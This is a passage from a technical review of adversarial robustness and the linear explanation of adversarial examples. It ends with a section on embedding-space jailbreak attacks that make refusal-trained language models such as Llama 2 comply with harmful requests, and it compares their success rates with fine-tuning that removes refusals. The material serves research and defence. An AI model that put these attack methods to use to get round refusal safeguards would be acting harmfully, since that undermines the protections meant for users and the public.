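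*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) extended this to networks with one hidden layer. The output and the gradient are again about 1 in size, and for a smooth activation function the second derivative is at most about $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$, and the attacker needs to move the input only about one unit. By the error formula for linear predictions, the relative error after one unit is around $1/(2\sqrt d)$, or under 1% for 4,096 dimensions if the constants are close to 1. The paper also proves a version for ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In simulations with one hidden layer, a single step changed the output's sign in every case once the input dimension and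 the width were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

Later theorems cover more architectures. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved the result for any fixed number of layers, although the constants grow quickly with depth. It also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a deep enough random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which leaves the attacker nothing to exploit. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limit on width. Its proof requires the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction in which the attacker moves. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that one step also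 works on convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, if they have random weights, smooth activations and a fixed number of layers.

Results for trained networks are more limited. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer networks whose weights stay very close to their random starting values, a condition known as lazy training. One gradient step on the input still changes such a network's answer, whatever algorithm trained it. In the paper's experiments, however, networks became more robust when their weights could move further from the starting values. A language model trained on trillions of words is unlikely to meet the lazy training condition.

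Some trained networks are vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with randomness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows that in some settings, gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network leads to a vulnerable solution even though a robust one exists. A single perturbation then works on every example in the dataset, much like a universal embedding attack. For clustered data on which a trained ReLU network is known to be vulnerable, Min and Vidal proved in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) that changing the activation function makes the trained network robust. Whether training produces a robust network therefore depends on both the architecture and the data.

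None of these theorems covers a trained transformer. They concern networks that have no attention or normalisation and whose score starts close to zero relative to its gradient. Refusal training may push the score for refusing far from zero. If the score were ten times larger with the same gradient, the attacker would have to move ten times as far. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

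### Does a linear classifier have to be vulnerable?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original argument accounts for growth in the perturbation's effect but not in the score. If adding pixels multiplies both by the same factor, the attack gets no easier. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the dimension by more than 50. The perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits was as visible as before.

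The score $w^{\top}x$ grows as fast as the change caused by a signed perturbation only if the weights align well with the input. If most terms of $w^{\top}x$ share a sign, the score grows like $n$, as that change does. If the signs are mixed, as in a random function, the terms cancel and the score grows only like $\sqrt n$. An enlarged digit mostly repeats the information in the original pixels, so the weights can align with it equally well. The experiment with enlarged digits shows that more dimensions don't always help an attacker, but it doesn't contradict the random-network theorems, in which the alignment is poor.

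Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity alone is not enough to produce them. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier gave almost no weight to the noise, so an attacker had to turn the right half from black through grey to white to change its answer. A person would then agree that the picture had changed class.

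This counterexample matters less for embedding-space attacks, because nobody looks at the vectors. An image attack fails if it visibly turns the picture into something else, but an attacker with a language model's weights only needs the model to produce the output they want. Still, we can't tell from a model's linearity how far the attacker must move the input.

Their own explanation was that training data occupy only a thin part of the input space. A boundary can separate the data perfectly and still be tilted so that it lies very close to them in a direction along which they hardly vary. Training on ordinary examples does little to correct the tilt. This may also describe language models well, since ordinary training uses only embeddings from the vocabulary table and so does not directly check the model's behaviour between them. The tilt explanation is compatible with the linear one, because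 the tilt could determine how close the boundary is while local linearity makes the boundary easy to find.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation more directly by tracing the linear pieces of image classifiers along straight lines. An original picture and its attacked version lay in different pieces, and the signed gradient direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concluded that this falsified the explanation's basic assumption. But the explanation does not require both pictures to lie in the same piece. As Szymkowiak and colleagues point out, the linear regime can extend across many pieces if the gradient changes little between neighbouring ones. The finding about the gradient direction is harder to dismiss. In small networks trained on MNIST, *Neural Expansion* (2026) likewise found that the linear approximation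 held only about a third as far along the most sensitive directions as along the least sensitive ones.

### A straighter loss can be harder to attack

Even a perfectly linear function is robust if its slope is small. If the gradient entries in the table were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the signed step over twenty vectors would lower the loss by 0.041 instead of 4.10, and the linear prediction would be just as accurate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that an image classifier's average gradient size closely tracked its vulnerability. Penalizing the gradient during training protected their networks even against multi-step attacks. They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had bottomed out could slightly improve accuracy on new images, but greatly increased the gradients and made the networks easier to attack.

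Researchers still sometimes treat steepness as a sign of linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), for instance, measures how linear a network is by how much accuracy it loses under the one-step attack. Accuracy could drop more because the network's loss is straighter or because it is steeper, and the measure can't separate the two.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured straightness separately. For perturbations within a ball $B(\epsilon)$, they defined the worst error of the linear prediction as

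$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\delta\in B(\epsilon)}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the correct label. The change in the loss under any allowed attack is then at most

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

The bound is small only when the slope along the perturbation and the linear error are both small. Qin and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty on both terms. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 47.0% of the classifier's answers stayed correct under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 units out of 255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, which trains a network directly on attacked inputs. At 16 units, only about 6% of answers stayed correct with either method.

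If linearity causes vulnerability, it seems odd that making the loss more linear should help. Part of the answer is that a loss can't be steep and straight around an input that the model already classifies confidently. When the probability $p$ of the correct label is close to 1, the loss is close to zero and almost flat as a function of the raw scores. A perturbation that could change those scores a lot would carry the loss up around a bend. Qin and colleagues made this precise with the bound

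$$|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x)+|e(\delta)|\big)},$$

where $e(\delta)$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. For $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.01$, and ignoring $e$, the predicted change in the loss can be at most 0.15. Forcing the loss to be straight therefore also forces it to be shallow.

An embedding-space attacker usually works with a different loss, measured on a target reply to which the model assigns very low probability. For $p=10^{-6}$, the same formula allows a predicted change of 141. The experiments of Qin and colleagues show that straightness alone doesn't make a network vulnerable, but they don't show that a straight loss would protect a refusal-trained model from this attack, because the loss on an unlikely target can be both straight and steep.

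### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Making the loss more curved can also appear to make a model more robust. Qin and colleagues compared networks adversarially trained on attacks of different strengths. When the training attacks took only one or two gradient steps, the loss became jagged and $\gamma$ was around 10. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1. The networks with the jagged loss resisted weak attacks, but under the strongest attack their accuracy was 0%, compared with about 46% for the others. Training with weak attacks had made the gradient misleading without removing the perturbations that fooled the network. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

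A loss with one adjustable number $t$ shows how it works. Let

$$\ell(t)=5-t+0.2\sin(20t).$$

The loss falls from 5 at $t=0$ to 4.18 at $t=1$, even though the slope at $t=0$ is $+3$, which would predict a rise. The ripple is too small to prevent the fall, but it reverses the sign of the slope at the starting point. An attacker who averaged the slope over nearby points, or tried $t=1$, would find the better direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work that used a similar method, reconstructing approximate gradients, to break a series of real masked-gradient defences.

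Penalising curvature makes a network harder to attack. Qin and colleagues describe a method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had noticed that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss, which is greatest along the gradient. They penalised the curvature directly and got results comparable to adversarial training with much less computation. In a stricter test by Qin and colleagues, on smaller images, this method kept 45.5% of answers correct, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training and 52.8% for their own method. Under the strongest attack, all three kept far more answers correct than the networks with jagged losses did.

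A small perturbation that has the attacker's desired effect can exist even when the gradient doesn't lead the attacker to it. To a first approximation, the slope of the loss determines how much a small perturbation can change the loss, and how close to linear the loss is determines how well the gradient works for finding that perturbation.

| | Nearly straight loss | Strongly curved loss |
|---|---|---|
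| **Steep** | One or a few gradient steps succeed | Small effective perturbations may exist, but the gradient can miss them |
| **Shallow** | Small perturbations do little, and the attacker must move further | The starting gradient reveals little about what larger perturbations will do |

Geometric arguments show that in a high-dimensional space most inputs can lie close to the boundary between two answers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an argument of this type. Montanari and Wu observe that such arguments explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why one gradient step finds them. Local linearity explains why one step is enough to find them, but not why the slope is large enough for a short step to change the answer.

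The difference between movement and search is less sharp when the attacker has no limit on distance, as in the attack by Schwinn and colleagues. With a shallow slope, the attacker then has to move further but may still succeed. The shallow slope may not make each step smaller, because the signed update doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

### Five predictions

Researchers can test the linear explanation on language models through five predictions.

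1. A successful attack should need few gradient steps. One step should be enough if the linear approximation holds over the whole distance, and a handful if the gradient turns slowly along the way. Quick success is only moderate evidence, because a steep loss with a gentle curve would also be easy to descend.

2. The gradient at the starting point should accurately predict how much the loss changes at the size of perturbation that makes the attack succeed. A success rate can't replace this measurement, since an attack may succeed after the linear prediction has failed badly.

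3. A random perturbation of the same length should be far weaker. If the gradient is spread evenly, the difference should be about 64-fold for one vector of 4,096 numbers and about 286-fold for twenty.

4. At a fixed limit on the perturbation, success should increase with the size of the gradient and with the number of coordinates the attacker controls. The effect on the loss should grow like $n$ if the gradient entries keep their size as the attacker adds vectors, and like $\sqrt n$ if the total length of the gradient stays the same.

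5. Shrinking the gradient should protect a model against perturbations of limited size, while bending the loss should only hide the weakness. Attacks with more steps, several starting points or smoothed gradients should then succeed again. If a model stayed robust to such attacks because its loss was bent, and its gradient was as large as before, the linear explanation would be in serious trouble.

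## How far does the linear approximation hold in trained models?

The linear explanation holds only if the gradient at the starting point predicts the loss at the distance where an attack succeeds. The most detailed measurements come from image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector of features. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested seven encoders and found that the linear prediction usually fails before the pixels have changed by a third of one brightness step.

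### The linear range of image encoders

When an image $x$ changes by a step of length $\eta$ in direction $u$, the features of an encoder $\Phi$ move by $\Delta_\eta(u)=\Phi(x+\eta u)-\Phi(x)$. The linear prediction for this movement is $\eta Ju$. Szymkowiak and colleagues compare the two with a size ratio and a mean cosine,

$$r_\eta=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_\eta(u)\|^2}{\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Ju\|^2},\qquad c_\eta=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Delta_\eta(u)\cdot Ju}{\|\Delta_\eta(u)\|\,\|Ju\|}\right],$$

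where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the directions tested. Both equal 1 for a linear map, and the departure scale is the smallest $\eta$ at which either strays from 1 by more than the tolerance. The unit is the gray level, a root-mean-square pixel change of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for each, 2,048 random directions plus the direction in which the Jacobian predicts the largest response. The table gives median departure scales in gray levels. The smallest change tested was 0.0066.

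| Encoder | Training | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 0.15 | 0.82 | about 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | Labelled images | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | Labelled images | 0.16 | 0.70 | about 0.007 or less |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
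| ConvNeXt-V2-T | Unlabelled images | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.013 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.05 | 0.17 | about 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with captions | 0.17 | 0.60 | about 0.007 or less |

The last column matters more to an attacker than the random directions do, because any gradient computed through the encoder is a combination of the directions to which the encoder is sensitive. The Jacobian predicts that a small input change along the most sensitive direction will move the features 130 to 220 times as far as an equal change along a random one. When the change was about one gray level, the squared movement for the sensitive direction was at most 3.2% of the prediction, so the features moved less than a fifth as far as predicted. For random directions, they moved farther than predicted. A change along the most sensitive direction therefore moved the features at most about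 40 times as far as one along a random direction.

The Jacobian also misses directions that matter at larger distances from the input. In ResNet-50, it predicts no response in at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. But for most images, a change of about one gray level confined to those dimensions moved the features of trained encoders as much as the Jacobian predicts for a typical random direction.

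Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how fast the features of four encoders moved as the image changed along random directions. The speed stayed above its starting value up to the largest change they tested, so the encoders did not become less sensitive. But the direction of movement changed, and in the three encoders trained on labelled images it had little in common with the starting direction after a change of one or two gray levels. Movements in different directions partly cancel, so the features move less in total than the linear approximation predicts. An attacker who recomputes the gradient can still find a steep direction at each new point.

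Training shortened the linear range, by a large factor in two cases. With random weights, the median departure scale was 13.2 gray levels for ConvNeXt-T and 6.9 for ViT-S/16, and training reduced it by factors of about 110 and 43, respectively. For ResNet-50, it was only 0.26 before training. The theorems about one-step attacks on random networks may therefore apply to networks that are much closer to linear than trained ones.

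Adversarial training made encoders less sensitive but did not reliably extend the linear range. In ResNet-50 models trained against perturbations of increasing total length, the mean squared length of the predicted response fell about 1,700-fold, so the features moved about 41 times less for the same tiny change. The linear range, however, stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels. When training instead limited the change to each pixel, limits of up to 4 gray levels made the linear range two to three times as long, while a limit of 8 shortened it to 0.09 gray levels. Even the longest of these ranges was below one gray level. Adversarial training can evidently protect a network by making it less sensitive without making it much more linear.

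### An inaccurate prediction can still guide an attack

DeepFool is an attack that treats a classifier as linear, steps just past the nearest predicted label boundary, and repeats the calculation until the label changes. On a linear classifier, the first step would always succeed. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images across four classifiers. This step was usually longer than the departure scale, even though its median length was at most 0.13 gray levels.

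The success rate understates how accurate the prediction was, because a step that covers 94% of the distance to a boundary leaves the label unchanged and counts as a failure. In the median image, the first step changed the difference between the two scores by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. The median number of steps needed to change the label was one when the first step lay within the linear range, and three or four when it was more than ten times as long as that range. The final perturbation was typically within 0.6% of the shortest one that would have worked in the same direction.

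ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, is a closer parallel to the signed update in embedding attacks. It moves every pixel by 0.357 gray levels according to the sign of a gradient, to raise the classifier's confidence. In the median image, this step was 2.8 to 24 times as long as the departure scale. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in confidence in at least 97.8% of images, but the change was only 31% to 64% as large as predicted. ODIN's confidence measure is almost linear in the raw scores, so the shortfall came from the encoder.

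### Why another study found classifiers almost linear

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, described image classifiers as almost linear over the distance to a typical adversarial example. They wanted a better way to choose which wrong label an attack should aim for. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and the standard test suite, AutoAttack, aims at the nine that score highest after the current one. If a classifier is linear, the label with the nearest boundary is the $j$ that minimises

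$$\frac{N_\ell(x)-N_j(x)}{\|\nabla N_\ell(x)-\nabla N_j(x)\|},$$

where $N_j$ is the score for label $j$ and $\ell$ is the current label. The numerator is the gap that the attacker has to close, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a small change can close it.

Their attack, MALT, ranks labels by this quantity. It fooled the classifiers on every image that AutoAttack did and a few more, and it was about five times faster on ImageNet. Most of the speedup came from dropping AutoAttack's other attacks. On one robust classifier, the same attack left 59.94% of answers correct when aimed at the nine highest-scoring labels and 59.84% when aimed at MALT's choices. Better targeting therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which is weak evidence for linearity.

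Melamed and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changed within the region that the attacks could reach. It changed very little along random directions and considerably more along the gradient. By their formal definition, the relative change should shrink towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. It was about the same for a classifier with 3,072 input dimensions and one with 150,528, which is compatible with the definition but doesn't show that the classifiers meet it. Both classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which tends to reduce curvature.

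The two studies can both be right because ranking labels requires less accuracy than predicting a whole feature vector. Suppose the linear formula puts one boundary at a distance of 0.20 and another at 0.50, while the true distances are 0.36 and 0.55. The first estimate is much too low, but the order is still correct. Because the second estimate is 2.5 times the first, the order would change only if the ratio of true to estimated distance were more than 2.5 times as large for the first boundary as for the second. The departure scale registers a 10% error in the size of the response even if the error doesn't affect which label is nearest. An attacker who recomputes the gradient at each step needs even less accuracy, because each step only has to lower the loss.

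### Flat regions in language models

Language models have a different kind of nonlinearity, which can make the gradient understate what a larger change will do. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer. They then replaced one vector with a series of mixtures,

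$$A+\alpha(B-A),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and measured how far the final layer's output moved from its original value. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

For prompts that called for different continuations, the output barely changed at first, then jumped near the middle and levelled off again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was", followed by either "very" or "in". The difference between the raw scores of the two most likely next tokens followed a similar pattern. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as one about a cloud of mist and one about a cloud of dust, the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues inferred that the space contains large stable regions with sharp borders, and that similar prompts tend to lie in the same region.

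A linear prediction made where the score difference is nearly flat can greatly underestimate a later rise. Suppose the score difference follows $\mathrm{sigmoid}(20(\alpha-0.5))$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope at $\alpha=0$ is about 0.0009, so the linear prediction for the whole path is a rise of 0.0009. The actual rise is almost 1, more than a thousand times as much. An attacker who uses signed updates, which ignore the gradient's magnitude, could still cross the flat region if the signs were right.

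In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the borders were sharper in larger models of both families, as measured by the steepest part of the curve. They also sharpened during training, whereas models with random weights responded almost linearly. This matches what Szymkowiak and colleagues saw in two of their three image encoders. If the trend continues, results from small models will overstate how linear the largest ones are along such paths.

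Janiak and colleagues reported similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. They gave no data or explanation for the exception. Their perturbations also differ from an attacker's, because they moved a single vector, after the first layer, towards another prompt's activation. A flat response in that direction doesn't rule out a steep one along the gradient.

Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign along a path while the output crossed only one visible border. The number of gates that switch is therefore a poor indicator of how far the whole model's response departs from linearity.

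### Steering vectors and image inputs

Researchers who steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream often assume that twice the vector will have twice the effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* (2026), tests this assumption. Adding $\alpha$ times the vector changes the loss by approximately

$$g\alpha+\tfrac12h\alpha^2+\tfrac16k\alpha^3,$$

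where $g$, $h$ and $k$ are the first, second and third derivatives along the vector. The post sets a limit on $\alpha$ at the point where the second and third terms could together reach a share $\tau$ of the first:

$$\tfrac12|h|\alpha+\tfrac16|k|\alpha^2=\tau|g|.$$

The formula is cautious, since the two correction terms may cancel, but it leaves out higher derivatives.

The post's experiments covered eight small language models, including two Mamba models, which are not transformers. The correlation between the calculated and measured limits ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. At the usual multiplier of 1, the response failed the linearity test on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. The experiments also covered attribution patching, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. The estimates were only 23% to 47%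 of the true effect.

These figures show that first-order estimates often fail at the distances researchers use for steering. They don't show how far an embedding can move before these estimates fail, because steering changes the model's activations partway through, and steering vectors vary in length, so a multiplier of 1 is not a fixed distance.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Router*, measured linearity in three models that accept both images and text. Their attack uses a single image perturbation to make a model give different chosen answers to different kinds of picture. Their explanation of how it works treats the image features as linear around the perturbation $\delta$. To check this, they added a picture $v$ at increasing strength $\alpha$ and computed

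$$\frac{\|\phi(\delta+\alpha v)-\phi(\delta)-\alpha J_\delta v\|}{\|\phi(\delta+\alpha v)\|},$$

where $\phi$ gives the image features and $J_\delta$ is the Jacobian at the perturbation.

| Model | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=10$ | $\alpha=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| InternVL3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

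Li and colleagues conclude that all three models are locally linear for small enough steps, but their error measure is lenient. It divides the error by the length of the feature vector instead of the length of the change in it. If a step changed the features by 5% of their length and the prediction missed 60% of that change, the measured error would be only 0.03. InternVL3's low errors therefore don't show that the Jacobian predicted its response well.

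For a smooth function within its linear range, making a step ten times as long should make the linear approximation's error about a hundred times as large. Qwen2.5-VL's error rose only 2.3-fold between steps of 0.1 and 1, so the smaller step was probably already beyond the linear range, unless rounding in the arithmetic inflated its error. The measurements start from an adversarial perturbation and may not apply near an ordinary picture.

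### What token searches reveal

Attacks that search for text provide another check on the gradient. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which builds a string of tokens by swapping one at a time. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the embedding at that position from $E_a$ to $E_b$, and the first-order estimate of the effect on the loss is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx g\cdot(E_b-E_a),$$

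where $g$ is the gradient at that position. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. GCG uses the estimates to make a shortlist, runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps to find their exact losses, and keeps the best one. If the estimates were accurate, GCG could skip the second stage.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, compared the estimated and true rankings of the shortlisted swaps. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Penalising tokens whose embeddings lay far from the current token's raised it to 0.285, as expected if the linear estimate worsens with distance. On Llama-2-7B, favouring the swaps with the best raw estimates lowered the attack's final loss only from 0.350 to 0.347. Adding the distance penalty lowered it to 0.268.

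The figure of 0.044 understates the gradient's usefulness because it covers only swaps that already had good estimates, and so doesn't show whether they were better than swaps chosen at random from the whole vocabulary. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* partly tests this by replacing GCG's exact gradient with a rough estimate from the model's hidden states, while still checking exact losses. On Qwen2.5-3B, the attack succeeded on 50.9% of harmful test requests with the rough gradient and 49.4% with the exact one. Random strings with no search succeeded on 5.9%. GCG can evidently work with poor gradients because it checks exact losses, but the experiment didn't test checking random swaps, so the gradient's own contribution remains unclear.

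Token swaps also test the linear approximation over much longer distances than small embedding perturbations do. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied perturbations that could change every number in the embeddings by up to 0.001 or 0.002. In two small models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2 small, this was 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Even the shortest possible swap is therefore about 14 to 33 times as large as these perturbations, and GCG's swaps can be even longer because it shortlists tokens without regard to distance. The gradient could be unreliable for swaps and still accurate for a single small step in an embedding attack.

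Even these small perturbations may affect some parts of a model much more than others. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that particular attention heads in GPT-2 would keep giving the most weight to the same token. For changes of up to 0.0005, they succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head and on only 1.7% for another. The contrast suggests that a single average for the whole model could hide large differences, although a failed proof doesn't mean the attention shifts. Whether a linear range of this size would help an attacker depends on how far successful attacks move the embeddings.

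### The ratio that would test the explanation directly

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* provides the closest evidence from embedding attacks. It compares the success rates of one gradient step and ten on harmful requests that the models had refused before the attack.

| Model | One signed step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 72.1% |
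| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 49.3% |

Ten-step attacks succeeded nearly three times as often as one-step attacks. If the attacker's objective were exactly linear and each number in the embedding could change by up to a fixed amount, one full-sized signed step would reach the best permitted point, and more steps wouldn't help. So, provided both attacks had the same limit, the objective must be noticeably nonlinear within the permitted region. The first gradient was still useful, since one step was enough for between an eighth and a quarter of the requests. But we can't tell from success rates how accurate the linear prediction was, because an attack may need only a fraction of the predicted change to succeed.

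A direct test would divide the actual change in the loss by the change that the gradient predicts. For one step of an attack, from $e^t$ to $e^{t+1}$, the ratio is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\mathcal{L}(e^{t+1})-\mathcal{L}(e^t)}{\nabla_e\mathcal{L}(e^t)\cdot(e^{t+1}-e^t)}.$$

With the signed update, the denominator is $-\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, where $\alpha$ is the step size. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the loss fell by less than predicted, a ratio above 1 means it fell by more, and a negative ratio means it rose. None of the studies cited here reports this ratio for an embedding attack on a language model. The ODIN and DeepFool figures are close equivalents for image classifiers.

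Researchers would also need the same ratio for the whole attack,

$$\rho_{\text{total}}=\frac{\mathcal{L}(e^T)-\mathcal{L}(e^0)}{\nabla_e\mathcal{L}(e^0)\cdot(e^T-e^0)},$$

where $e^T$ is the first point at which the attack succeeds. If this were close to 1 for most requests, the starting gradient would have predicted the result, as the strong form of the linear explanation requires. If it were far from 1 while the ratios for single steps stayed close to 1, the model would be nearly linear over each step but not over the full distance. Any smooth function meets that weaker condition when the steps are short enough, so the result would mean little without the step length. Step ratios that were positive but well below 1 would show that the attack was descending a curved surface, and the linear explanation would add little to that description.

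The logarithm in the loss can also lower the ratio, even if the raw scores respond linearly. Researchers could separate the two effects by also computing the ratio for the raw scores. The distinction matters less at the start of an attack, when the target's score is far below the competing scores.

Comparing the gradient step with a random perturbation of the same length would show whether the gradient direction still changes the loss more at that distance. The calculation needs enough numerical precision that rounding errors don't obscure small changes in the loss. Running the test on the same model before and after refusal training would show whether the training changed the slope of the loss, its curvature, or only how far an attacker has to move the embeddings.

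## What have embedding attacks on refusal training shown?

Embedding-space attacks can make a refusal-trained model agree to a harmful request within about ten gradient steps, which fits the linear explanation. But the original experiments did not measure how far the vectors moved, and a 2026 study overcame refusals with random noise, without using gradients. Reported success rates range from 17% to 100%, partly because researchers count successes differently.

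### The 2024 experiments

Schwinn and colleagues tested 520 harmful requests on four older models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 is the most informative of the four. GCG had already succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 56% for Llama 2. The other two models are LlamaGuard, which is a classifier for labelling unsafe text, and Mistral, which they list in its base version, without refusal training.

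They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, such as "Sorry". They also generated replies at about twenty points during each optimisation, so they could score the same attack in more than one way. These are the results with twenty added vectors.

| Attack | Model | One reply scored | Any reply counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Llama 2 | 68.5% | 100% |
| Individual | Vicuna | 93.3% | 97.9% |
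| Universal | Llama 2 | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Universal | Vicuna | 71.2% | 97.7% |

For individual attacks, the single scored reply comes from the first step where the model gives the target opening. For universal attacks, it comes from the final block of vectors.

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can generate many replies and keep the best one. Counting any success is therefore a fair measure of what such an attacker can obtain, but a poor measure of how reliable one set of vectors is. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

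$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If tries were independent, an attack that works 15% of the time would succeed at least once in twenty tries 96% of the time. Replies from neighbouring steps of one optimisation resemble each other, so the real gain from repeated tries is smaller.

The evaluation method may also have raised the success rates. Schwinn and colleagues generated each reply from the request, the added vectors and the target opening, so the model continued a reply that already agreed to help. They did not report how often the opening succeeds without the vectors.

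Individual attacks took nine steps on average to produce the affirmative opening and were about ten thousand times faster than comparable searches over words. On Llama 2, the reply generated once the attack reached that opening passed the keyword check for only 54% to 69% of requests, depending on the number of added vectors.

The linear explanation predicts that success should rise with the number of coordinates the attacker controls, if the size of the perturbation is limited. The success rate of individual attacks on Llama 2 rose from 89.4% with one vector to 100% with twenty when a success in any reply counted. The number of vectors made little difference to individual attacks on the other models, where the success rate was already close to 100%. Universal attacks sometimes got worse with more vectors. When Schwinn and colleagues fitted the vectors to a quarter of the requests and tested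 them on requests they had not used, the success rate of the final attack on Llama 2 fell from 89.7% with one vector to 66.9% with twenty, probably because extra vectors made it easier to overfit. These results are a weak test of the prediction because the attacks had no size limit.

### Embedding attacks compared with fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights could also remove refusals by fine-tuning the model. Schwinn and colleagues fitted a universal attack to 130 of the requests and tested it on the other 390. It succeeded on 93.6% of them after 90 steps, while a version of Llama 2 they fine-tuned for 50 steps complied with 88.8%. The attack matched the fine-tuned model after 30 steps. It needed a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did, and no examples of harmful text.

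The attack's lead over fine-tuning depends on when the attacker stops. Universal attacks did worse at the final step than at earlier ones, and with requests divided the same way, the final vectors for Llama 2 succeeded at most 89.7% of the time. Fine-tuning's 88.8% also came from a short run on a small set of conversations, so a longer run might well have done better. The comparison still shows that a few added vectors can undo refusals about as well as brief fine-tuning.

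### What the judges miss

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, reran the 2024 attack with stricter scoring. They generated one final reply per request and counted it as harmful only if two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both rated it harmful. They also reported the result of a keyword check for the same 520 requests.

| Model | No refusal phrase | Both judges found harm |
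|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7% | 18.1% |

On a second set of 320 requests, the judges found harm in 17% to 39% of replies. Across both sets, 32.7% of the attack's replies passed the keyword check although both judges found them safe. Some of these replies repeated one token hundreds of times, refused in Chinese, or offered a screenplay instead of what the user had requested. Another 14.6% failed the keyword check although both judges found them harmful, often because the reply complied but warned that the activity was illegal.

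Stricter judging can't be the only reason these rates are lower than those from 2024, because the keyword rate on Llama 2 was lower too, at 40.6% compared with 68.5% or 100% in the original paper. Li and colleagues scored a single reply, and may have implemented the attack less effectively than its inventors did.

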